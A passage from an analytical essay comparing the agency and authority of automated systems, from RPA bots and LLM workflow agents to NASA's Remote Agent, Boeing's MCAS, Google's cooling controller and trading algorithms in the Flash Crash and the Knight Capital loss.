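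This almost matches the factory robots that Chan and colleagues call autonomous but without agency. Their reason is that such robots affect only the product in front of them. That would not apply to the invoice robot, because its entries lead to payments outside the company. In the case that Wornow and colleagues describe, one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Yet the invoice robot seems to have no more agency than a welding arm, which is another reason to explain both cases in terms of underspecification.

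The invoice robot also fails the adaptation test. If an update made the "Save" button delete the bill, the robot would keep clicking it. Even if the clerk's queue filled up, the rule for clicking would stay the same until a person changed it. Two full-time employees did most of that work at the company with the invoice robot.

### What UiPath changed

UiPath started in Bucharest in 2005 and built its business on RPA. *The path to agentic automation* (2025), its annual report for the year to January 2025, gives the company's mission as providing the world's leading technology for agentic automation. UiPath (2026) called itself "a global leader in agentic automation" when it announced its results in March 2026.

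In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual filing that American regulators require, UiPath writes that its original RPA offering "remains the foundation of our platform today". The company still sells software robots for "rule-based tasks across desktop and web applications".

Other parts of the software are new in kind. With Agent Builder, customers can make language-model agents that set goals, plan their own steps and use the older robots as tools. Another product, Maestro, assigns each task in a longer process to a person, a robot or an agent. UiPath also says that its robots can adapt to changes in a program's screens "without manual reconfiguration", and it sells "self-healing" scripts for testing software. These repair features matter most for the adaptation test, because they would move some of the rewriting from employees to software. However, these are UiPath's own claims, and it gives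 no success rate in describing the features.

A company that installed an invoice robot in 2021 and has not changed it since is still running the same script, although the seller now calls its business agentic automation. A company that has rebuilt the process with Agent Builder is running something different, and one that has added a single agent to an old script is running a mixture of the two.

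In March 2026 UiPath reported an annualized renewal run-rate, its key measure of subscription business, of $1.853 billion. According to MarketBeat's *UiPath Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a summary of a call with investors, management tied about $200 million of this, or roughly 11%, to AI products. Management also said that about 90% of customers worth more than $1 million a year had adopted some AI product. The AI figures are second-hand, and an AI product need not be an agent, since software that reads scanned documents would also count. The figures suggest that most large customers have tried the new products but still spend far more on the rest of the platform.

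### A language model inside a fixed workflow

Researchers used a similar name before UiPath did in its annual report. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) proposed "agentic process automation", in which a language model takes over some of the human work by writing the workflow and making some of the decisions while the workflow runs.

In their demonstration, a manager asks the system to go through a spreadsheet of business lines, post the profits of consumer businesses in a chat channel, and, for businesses that sell to other companies, email the responsible managers a report with suggestions. GPT-4 turns this request into a seven-step workflow in Python. Five steps are ordinary software operations, such as reading the spreadsheet. The other two use a model. In one, the model classifies a business as selling to consumers or to companies based on a short description, which would be hard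 to capture in a rule. In the other, it writes the email.

The model has little freedom while the workflow runs. At the branching step it receives a list of branches and returns one of them, so it cannot choose a path that the workflow leaves out. It has more freedom when it writes the email to the managers, which describes feedback on one product as "overwhelmingly positive", although the product description that Ye and colleagues print mentions no feedback. They offer this one example as a proof of concept, so it shows that the arrangement can run but not how often it would work correctly.

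In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) classes RPA platforms with added language-model steps as "AI-enhanced workflows". Their designers fix the sequence of steps in advance, including any branches, and so also fix how many times a run calls a model. In a coding agent, by contrast, the model keeps choosing actions until it judges the task complete.

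Weber surveyed 22 systems, relying heavily on vendors' own descriptions, and found that the change in label from "copilot" to "agent" coincided with a change in the software. A copilot typically carries out single steps that the user can check, whereas the newer products plan and execute several steps and show the user only the outcome. This is evidence that "agent" can mark a real difference, but it comes from office assistants and programming tools, so it may not apply to RPA. Weber also defines an AI agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. Under this broad definition, an RPA vendor could truthfully advertise agents after adding one step that summarises emails.

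*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined what people build when they combine the two technologies. It analysed 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform on which users connect programs by drawing a diagram. Ye and colleagues had also used n8n. Every template included a language model, whose main task was generating text in 31% of templates, extracting information in 18%, and planning or agentic execution in 17%. Planning or agentic execution means reasoning through several steps, choosing tools and carrying the steps out. The model most often sat between two pieces of ordinary logic, as it did in 27% of the contexts where a model appeared.

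They used another language model to label the tasks, and its labels matched human ones in 192 of 200 cases. A more serious limitation is that templates are shared designs, so the figures do not show which workflows people run, or how often. The designs mostly use the model for a clerk's reading and writing, and use fixed steps to determine what happens next.

Few of the templates allow for the model being wrong. Of these templates, 1,829 include some form of error handling, but Tang and colleagues could connect it to the model's output in only 684, or 11% of all the templates. A script that cannot find a box usually stops, whereas a model can return a wrong amount in the correct format, and the next step will enter it in the accounts.

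*AutoRPA* (2026) uses a language model to write the RPA script. An agent first works through a task on the screen, then a second component turns its successful attempts into a script and revises it until it passes a set of checks. The finished script no longer needs the agent to choose each step, though it can still call a model to find a button that the stored description does not uniquely identify. Like a policy frozen after training, the script does not adapt by itself, but someone can rerun the writing process for a different screen.

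| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the steps | What happens when a button moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RPA | A developer, in advance | The robot may stop or make errors until a developer repairs the script |
| Language model inside a fixed workflow | Usually a developer, in advance, though the model may pick a branch | Any step that uses the screen can break as before |
| Script written by a language model | The model, in advance | Someone can run the writing process again |
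| Language-model agent operating the screen | The model, as it runs | The model can look for the button in its new place |

### Agent washing

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) warned of "agent washing", the rebranding of existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities". Its examples included RPA, chatbots and AI assistants. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real.

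That number is an analyst firm's estimate, and outsiders can't check it from the announcement, which doesn't list the 130 vendors or explain how Gartner counted them. The count must depend heavily on the definition. Weber's would admit any vendor with a language model in its product, while a definition that required software to complete whole business processes unaided might admit very few. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, so it benefits if the market seems hard to judge.

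The Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that many uses presented as agentic do not need an agent. She recommended agents for tasks that require decisions and ordinary automation for routine workflows. By that standard, a software robot that processes invoices usually does not need to be replaced with an agent.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) discussed agent washing again, but only in supply chain planning software, and gave no new count of vendors. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx told a conference that most agentic features in this market interpret questions, make recommendations or support conversation, without fundamentally changing how companies make decisions. Gartner advised buyers to be sceptical because many products do not independently reorder their objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt how they carry out a task. These criteria are much clearer than anything in the 2025 announcement, and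 the one about adapting is close to the adaptation test. They are also strict enough that some language-model agents might fail them.

Under Gartner's definition, a vendor that sold the six-step invoice script as an agent would clearly be agent washing. UiPath is a less clear case because it has added products in which a model does the planning.

### Robots and language-model agents on the same task

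Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a software robot and a language-model agent to do the same job. A breast specialist in Brazil had been logging in to a laboratory's website and downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. Both programs processed the same 69 patients, who had 71 eligible exams, in two rounds a week apart. For each exam on the site, the program had to decide whether to download the report, and to leave out duplicates and some surgical letters with similar names.

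| Both rounds together | Software robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 451 (98.90%) | 440 (96.49%) |
| Eligible reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted or duplicate reports downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The robot was about 13 times faster and about six times cheaper per report. Its lead in accuracy was much less impressive, at 11 decisions. The agent missed five reports, all in the first round, and found every eligible report in the second. Schulz and colleagues leave the reason for later research. They used the robot's logs to trace its errors to code that sometimes read the wrong part of the page, and the errors stopped once they corrected it. They also report that the agent collected every expected exam for all registered patients, which is hard to reconcile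 with the five reports it missed.

The conditions suited the robot because the website's layout did not change during the study. The agent's ability to interpret an unfamiliar page therefore added time and cost without much benefit. The cost figures cover computing and calls to the model but leave out the developers' time, which makes scripts expensive.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models of 2025. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes, so the accuracy result is weak evidence about language-model agents in general. But it would normally cost more per call, so a company that wanted better accuracy from the agent might face an even larger cost gap.

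The agent also had less to decide than its name suggests. Schulz and colleagues instructed it to log in if necessary, search for the patient's full name and then the first name, list the relevant exams, and open each one. Ordinary code, much of it shared with the robot, did the filtering and captured the files, and the model was instructed not to extract the reports itself. This was sensible engineering, meant to save money and avoid confusion, but it means the study compares two ways of clicking through a website more than two ways of deciding what to do.

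Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment to support the view that agents cope better with changing screens. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared UiPath's software with Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets the language model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They used three practice tasks from a public website.

| Task | UiPath: successful runs and time | Agent: successful runs and time | Time to build: UiPath / agent |
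|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10, 139.8 s | 0 of 1 | 40 min / not completed |
| Report when a share price falls below $70 | 10 of 10, 53.9 s | 9 of 10, 109.8 s | 38 min / 10 min |
| Copy the details of four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 202.8 s | 240 min / 15 min |

The changing form tests adaptability most directly, and the script succeeded every time. A script can handle a shuffled form by finding each field by its label, as long as the labels stay the same and the developer knows the fields will move. The agent's only run failed because the application froze. Průcha and colleagues base their claim about adaptability partly on what they saw before the freeze, when the agent kept finding the right fields as the layout changed. The observation is plausible, since the model works from screenshots, but it comes from one unfinished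 run of an early test version of the tool.

Průcha and colleagues began with simple instructions and switched to complete, step-by-step ones after the application kept freezing. The instructions for the share-price task had five numbered steps, from opening the browser to reporting the price. As in the study by Schulz and colleagues, people ended up writing much of the agent's script in English.

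Neither study tested adaptability properly. That would require finishing both programs, then renaming a field or moving a button without warning and counting the runs that still succeed.

The agent was, however, much quicker to build, although Průcha and colleagues built each program only once. The invoice script took about 240 minutes, including an hour of reading documentation and an hour lost to a formatting mistake, while the agent's instructions took about 15 minutes. One run of the agent cost about $0.28. If a developer's time costs $40 an hour, the 225 minutes saved are worth $150, enough to pay for about 540 runs, or some 2,100 invoices at four per run. A firm would process that many in about four years at ten invoices a week, or by the third day at a thousand a day. This calculation leaves out the price of an RPA licence and the cost of dealing with the four runs in ten that failed.

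## Control software in aircraft, spacecraft and data centres

Control software runs machinery by reading sensors and sending commands to engines, valves, pumps or the moving parts of an aircraft's wings and tail. A wrong command to the tail changes the aircraft's path within seconds, so there can be much less time to correct it than to correct an invoice robot's wrong entry in the accounts.

NASA's Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's activities and did no harm. MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software, moved part of the tail when one sensor's reading passed a threshold, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. Google's data-centre cooling software at first recommended settings to operators and later changed them itself.

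### Goals for a spacecraft

Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a list of timed commands. The Remote Agent software instead accepted goals and worked out the commands on board. NASA tried it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The software's manager, Doug Bernard, said it could "create and carry out its own plans" to achieve the goals it received, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, an announcement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission.

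One example of such a goal, from *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), is to photograph certain asteroids over the next week while running the engine 90% of the time. The actual experiment had simpler goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The *planner* turned these goals into a timetable, using a model of the spacecraft that listed the possible activities and the conditions for each. For the orbit goal, it worked roughly like this.

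1. Working out the orbit requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner asks the navigation software which asteroids to use.
2. The camera has to point at each asteroid. If the probe is facing another way, the planner adds a turn and asks the attitude-control software how long the turn will take.
3. The model forbids taking pictures while the engine is thrusting, so the planner puts the two at different times.
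4. Thrusting has its own conditions. The probe must hold a fixed direction, the engine must be on standby before and after, and 2,416 watts of power must be available.
5. If the activities don't fit together, the planner undoes one of its choices and tries another. It can also drop a low-priority goal.

Each plan took between 50 and 90 minutes to produce on the probe's computer.

The *executive* was the part of Remote Agent that carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked the results. Much like a thermostat, it treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain period. If a device had to stay on until noon and went off at eleven, the executive would switch it on again.

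The *fault-diagnosis module*, Livingstone, used a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. Suppose the executive commands a switch to turn off, but a sensor still measures a current of 0.3 amps. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits both the commands and the readings. It might report that the switch is still on and recommend sending the command again. If every remedy fails, the executive puts the probe on standby and requests a new plan from the planner that works without the broken part.

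### The experiment and the deadlock

To test how Remote Agent handled faults, the team fed it false sensor readings. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. After several failed attempts to turn it off, the planner made a new plan that left the camera on. In another, the probe's orientation drifted as if a valve were stuck in one of two thrusters. Livingstone couldn't identify which valve it was, but it found a way of steering that would work in either case.

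The experiment began on 17 May 1999. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes the planner as the first automatic one to operate in interplanetary space. It immediately surprised its builders by repeatedly undoing its choices and trying others, although an identical planner on the ground had solved what they thought was the same problem the day before. The plan made in space turned out to be correct. The engineers later found that the probe had a different file of asteroids, so its planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

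At around seven the next morning, the engine failed to stop when it should have. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out code that would have kept the two from interfering with each other. The omission mattered only if the processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had not happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The probe was in no danger, and the operators stopped the experiment after achieving about 70% of its objectives.

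The team wrote and tested a six-hour scenario overnight to cover the rest. Deep Space 1's managers accepted the scenario but refused to send up the repair for the deadlock, because they thought the team had not tested it enough. Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May with the fault still in it. The deadlock did not recur. A lost message left the software with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error was harmless.

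NASA announced the outcome in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The title is accurate, but the objectives were mostly to show that each function could work in flight, and the team that built the software also reported the results. Remote Agent ran for about 20 hours before the deadlock and was due to run for six more on the Friday. A test this short can show that a planner can operate a spacecraft, but not how often it would fail over a mission lasting years.

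### How much of an agent was Remote Agent?

Remote Agent easily meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. Its commands changed what its sensors later reported, and it kept running until someone stopped it.

It also had a good deal of all four characteristics. Long-term planning was the clearest, since taking a picture at one time limited when the engine could run. Underspecification was high compared with a list of timed commands, but the engineers had described every available activity in the model. The planner could find a new arrangement of these activities but not a new way to navigate. It acted directly, without anyone approving each command, but controlled only some of the probe's systems.

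A thermostat fails the adaptation test because it cannot detect that its heater has become a cooler. Remote Agent passes the test only for failures its engineers had described in its model. It could detect that a switch no longer worked and plan around it without anyone rewriting the planner. If the command to turn left had started turning the probe right, Livingstone might have reported an unknown failure, but it could not have learned the new effect and used the command for right turns. Remote Agent depended on its engineers to handle changes of that kind.

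The engineers had also fixed the procedure for making new plans, but this alone does not show that the system's policy never changed. A mouse that learns where the cheese is may also have a fixed procedure for learning. If every fixed procedure counted against a system, it would be hard to see what system could qualify.

In a passage about risks, Bernard and colleagues themselves played down the novelty of Remote Agent. They wrote that its autonomous behaviour was "not qualitatively different" from that of conventional fault protection or attitude control, because all of these issue commands based on the spacecraft's current state. All of them do act directly on the spacecraft, but the comparison leaves out planning. Conventional fault protection usually puts a spacecraft into a safe state and waits for people to decide what to do next, whereas Remote Agent could make a new plan and continue.

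### One sensor and the tail of an aircraft

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to reduce the nose's tendency to rise at high angles of attack and to make the control column harder to pull. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

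The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS's rule was to act when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The design relied on pilots using the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. Pulling on the column normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing designed part of this safeguard to switch off while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling.

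On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21° higher than the right one. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the left sensor. The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Lion Air had not chosen the display, so the pilots got no warning, and MCAS did not compare the sensors either.

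KNKT's log lists 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes, from the pilots' final retraction of the flaps until the captain asked the first officer to take over. Each lasted one to seven seconds. The captain repeatedly reversed the stabiliser movement and roughly held his altitude, but he didn't tell the first officer how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter. The table shows the stabiliser setting, which was 5.4 units when the first officer took over, on a scale where zero is the nose-down limit.

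| Time (UTC) | Command | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS nose-down, about 3 seconds, then first officer nose-up, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer nose-up, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
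| 23:31:43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

Each eight-second command moved the setting by about two units, so three uncorrected commands would have taken it from 5.4 to the limit. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft still descended. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In 2019, a bad reading from the left sensor also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The SKYbrary aviation safety entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four activations in the six-minute flight. In the end, the crew could not overcome them with the control columns or the switches, and the crash killed everyone on board.

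### A reflex that could not check itself

By Franklin and Graesser's definition, MCAS qualifies as an agent about as well as a thermostat does. When MCAS lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, and the lower reading makes MCAS stop. On the Lion Air flight, the reading still moved with the aircraft but was about 21° too high, so the sensor could show a high angle of attack while the aircraft was diving. A candle under a thermostat's sensor would similarly make a cold room read as warm.

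MCAS rates highly on only one of the four characteristics, directness of impact. Boeing had specified the method as well as the purpose, and MCAS did no planning. A thermostat acts just as directly, so directness doesn't fully account for the danger. The danger also depended on MCAS's *authority*, meaning how far it could move the stabiliser, how often it could do so, and how hard it was for the pilots to overrule it.

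MCAS fails the adaptation test. It followed the same rule after the captain's twentieth correction as after the first. The size of each command depended on the angle of attack and the speed at that moment, not on what previous commands had done. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares the two sensors and makes only one nose-down movement each time the angle becomes too high. The new version would probably also fail the test, since people rewrote its rule, but it is much less dangerous because it has less authority and a check on its input.

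Livingstone had treated some of Deep Space 1's sensors as parts that could fail. If a switch appeared to be off while current was still flowing, the sensor might be wrong. MCAS had no way to allow for a faulty sensor, although other instruments on the Lion Air flight showed a fairly level aircraft at a relatively high speed, which did not fit a stall. A system can use such evidence without being able to plan, and comparing two sensor readings would have helped MCAS a great deal.

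### From cooling advice to cooling control

Data centre operators run pumps, chillers and cooling towers to keep servers within a safe temperature range, using as little electricity as possible. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced software that used neural networks, trained on past sensor readings, to predict how different settings would affect energy use, temperature and pressure. The software recommended settings, and the operators decided whether to apply them. Google reported that this could reduce the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

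The operators found that applying the advice took too much work, and asked whether the software could do it for them. In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that the software was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many combinations of settings, and chose the one that would use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked the instructions before carrying them out, and the operators could take back control at any time.

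Google said that the energy saving rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the software gathered more data. This 2018 figure was an average, while the higher 2016 figure was a maximum, and Google had deliberately limited the new version to a narrower range of settings for safety. The lower figure therefore does not show that direct control worked worse than advice.

DeepMind and Google later tried a related approach in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. All these figures come from the companies that built the software. Judging by the later ones, the gains depend heavily on the site and on how well its existing controls work.

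Directness of impact changed between the 2016 and 2018 versions. The task stayed the same, and so did the general method of predicting the effects of settings and picking the best ones. Underspecification and goal-directedness were high in both versions because the engineers specified low energy use and safety limits but not which settings to choose. One of Google's data-centre operators was struck that the software had learned to use winter weather to make unusually cold water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Planning was modest in both versions because the software looked only a short time ahead.

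Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the controller was an agent, but it is unclear whether the adviser was, because the adviser's output affected its later input only if an operator applied the advice. If the operator had approved every recommendation without reading it, the two versions would have been almost equivalent, apart from the delay. An operator therefore makes the system's effect less direct only to the extent that they consider the advice.

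Both versions do fairly well on the adaptation test. They choose settings because of their predicted effects, so different predictions lead to different choices. If an engineer secretly reversed the effect of a valve, the software would probably choose badly at first, then improve once it had trained on the new readings. Something might overheat before it improved, which is one reason for the safety limits.

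### Planning and authority vary separately

Google's software gained authority without needing a new way of choosing settings. Remote Agent, by contrast, could keep the same control of its hardware while making much simpler decisions. Its operators could let it plan on board, or they could make a plan on the ground and have its executive carry it out. The executive could operate the same engine and camera in both cases.

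| System | How it chose what to do | What it could do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, planning on board | Searched for a plan that met its goals | Operate some of the probe's systems |
| Remote Agent, following a plan from the ground | Carried out the plan and corrected faults | Operate some of the probe's systems |
| MCAS | Compared one sensor with a threshold | Repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down |
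| Cooling software, 2016 | Compared the predicted effects of settings | Give advice |
| Cooling software, 2018 | Compared the predicted effects of settings | Change the settings within limits |

Remote Agent's authority was also limited because either the ground team or the probe's own fault-protection software could shut it off with a single command. The engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the fault protection did. If it failed to fix a problem in time, the fault protection would shut it down and take over. The pilots of a 737 MAX could also disable MCAS with two switches beside the thrust levers that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but first they had to work out that the stabiliser was the problem.

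### Was MCAS simply a bad design?

A critic could reasonably object that MCAS was a design failure and that agency has nothing to do with it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the official report lists nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. Euronews (2019) summarises the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. An engineer could understand and fix each of these without asking whether MCAS was an agent.

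Chan and colleagues give the objection some support, because they distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, including faulty design assumptions. They are mainly worried about systems whose developers do not specify the behaviour in detail, whereas MCAS did what Boeing had specified, with terrible results.

The objection is a good reason not to call MCAS an agent in any demanding sense, but directness of impact is still relevant, as the aircraft's previous flight shows. The same faulty sensor was on board when the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before the crash. It set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the nose repeatedly went down. The captain then cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When he restored the power, the nose went down again, so he cut the power a second time. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for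 the rest of the flight and landed safely, with the stick shaker still going.

The stick shaker and MCAS both depended on the faulty sensor, but the stick shaker only warned the pilots, while MCAS moved the stabiliser. With MCAS disabled, the bad reading was a serious distraction that the crew could manage. The comparison with the next flight isn't perfect, because the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving. But the earlier crew switched the stabiliser motor off, on and off again during a single flight, which is good evidence that the bad reading was so dangerous because MCAS could move the stabiliser.

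Engineers can say all this using the word "authority" alone. The more practical risk is that people judge how much scrutiny a system needs by how sophisticated it is. Remote Agent's unfamiliar planner received a great deal of scrutiny. The team ran 269 tests of it on each of six versions of the software, and Deep Space 1's managers would not accept even a small repair without more testing. When Boeing sought approval for the aircraft, it did assess possible MCAS failures, but it relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct them. KNKT found that neither the pilots' manuals nor their training covered MCAS.

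## Trading programs that follow fixed rules

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large buy or sell order into smaller ones and decides when to send each one. A person, or another program, has already decided what to trade and how much. If a pension fund offers a million shares at once, it will run out of buyers at the current price and have to sell the rest for less. An execution algorithm might instead sell a few thousand shares a minute for several hours, which gives new buyers time to arrive.

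Execution algorithms split a large order, which traders call the parent order, into smaller child orders. Some sell equal amounts at equal intervals, while others sell more when the market is busy, because a busy market can usually absorb more. A program that follows a rule as simple as the one in MCAS can have the authority to trade billions of dollars' worth of assets.

### Nine per cent of the volume

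On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Prices were already volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Selling them would protect the company if the shares it owned fell. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

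By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini's price had fallen by 5.1%. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average rate of about 2,700 contracts a minute, the algorithm could have filled them all in under half a minute. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

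### A worked example

The rule's weakness is that volume measures trades, not buyers. If one program sells a contract to a second, which sells it to a third, volume rises by two even though no new investor has entered the market. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, the regulators found that this happened on a large scale. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, could not find enough other buyers and quickly passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

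Suppose everyone else trades a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm starts by selling 900, or 9% of that. If each contract goes to an investor who keeps it, it adds one trade to the volume. If fast programs instead resell each contract five times within the minute, it adds six.

| Minute | Sold by the algorithm, no reselling | Total volume | Sold by the algorithm, five resales | Total volume |
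|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 1,790 | 20,741 |

If *n* is the number of trades that each contract adds, the algorithm's sales settle at 900 / (1 − 0.09*n*) contracts a minute. That is 989 without reselling (*n* = 1) and 1,957 if each contract is resold five times (*n* = 6). Reselling therefore makes the algorithm sell about twice as fast, although outside investors want no more contracts than before. If *n* reaches 12, the formula no longer applies, because each minute's sales add enough volume to make the next minute's sales larger, without limit.

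The figures are invented. Like the algorithm, the example leaves out price, which affects how many people want to buy.

### How much did the algorithm explain?

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company said in a statement, which appears in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that its trades were only 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day and that the market normally absorbs sales of this size easily. The percentage is roughly right but a poor measure of the sale's effect, because the algorithm aimed for 9% of volume while it ran and the day's total includes the surge in trading during the crash.

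Several market participants told Euromoney that the sale was not the cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the official report as blaming no single culprit. Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010) listed bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers, all of which came before the sale.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of individual E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few contracts were left at the best price, these traders tended to take them first, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving. This raises the risk for slower firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, so those firms hold smaller positions and can absorb less of a sudden large sale. On this account, a large sale triggered the crash, but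 only because the market was already fragile.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the cost to the slower firms, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Their agreement with the official report is also weaker support than it seems, because the report based its account of the trigger partly on an early version of their analysis. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is also disputed.

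Waddell & Reed's best argument is that a sale of the same size on a calmer day might have done little harm. If so, the sale was not enough to cause a crash by itself. But the crash might not have happened without it, or might have been less deep if the algorithm had stopped selling when the price fell.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

The 2010 algorithm did what its users had told it to do, but on 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, did something nobody at the firm wanted. The program, SMARS, received customers' parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes the sequence of events.

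1. *2003.* Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. *2005.* Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a parent order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. *From 27 July 2012.* Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
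4. *8:01 a.m. on 1 August.* An internal system began to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.
5. *After the market opened.* Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the orders switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer had a working counter.
6. *During the next 45 minutes.* Staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, so more incoming orders set off Power Peg there too.

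SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. That is about 19,000 executions per order and nearly 1,500 per second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading, and paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

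Knight had an account for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff could see the account filling up, but their screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

### The three tests

The 2010 algorithm was an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition because it kept running and its sales added to the trading volume that determined its next sales. A thermostat's feedback reduces an error, but this feedback made the algorithm sell faster, and its rule did not define faster selling as an error.

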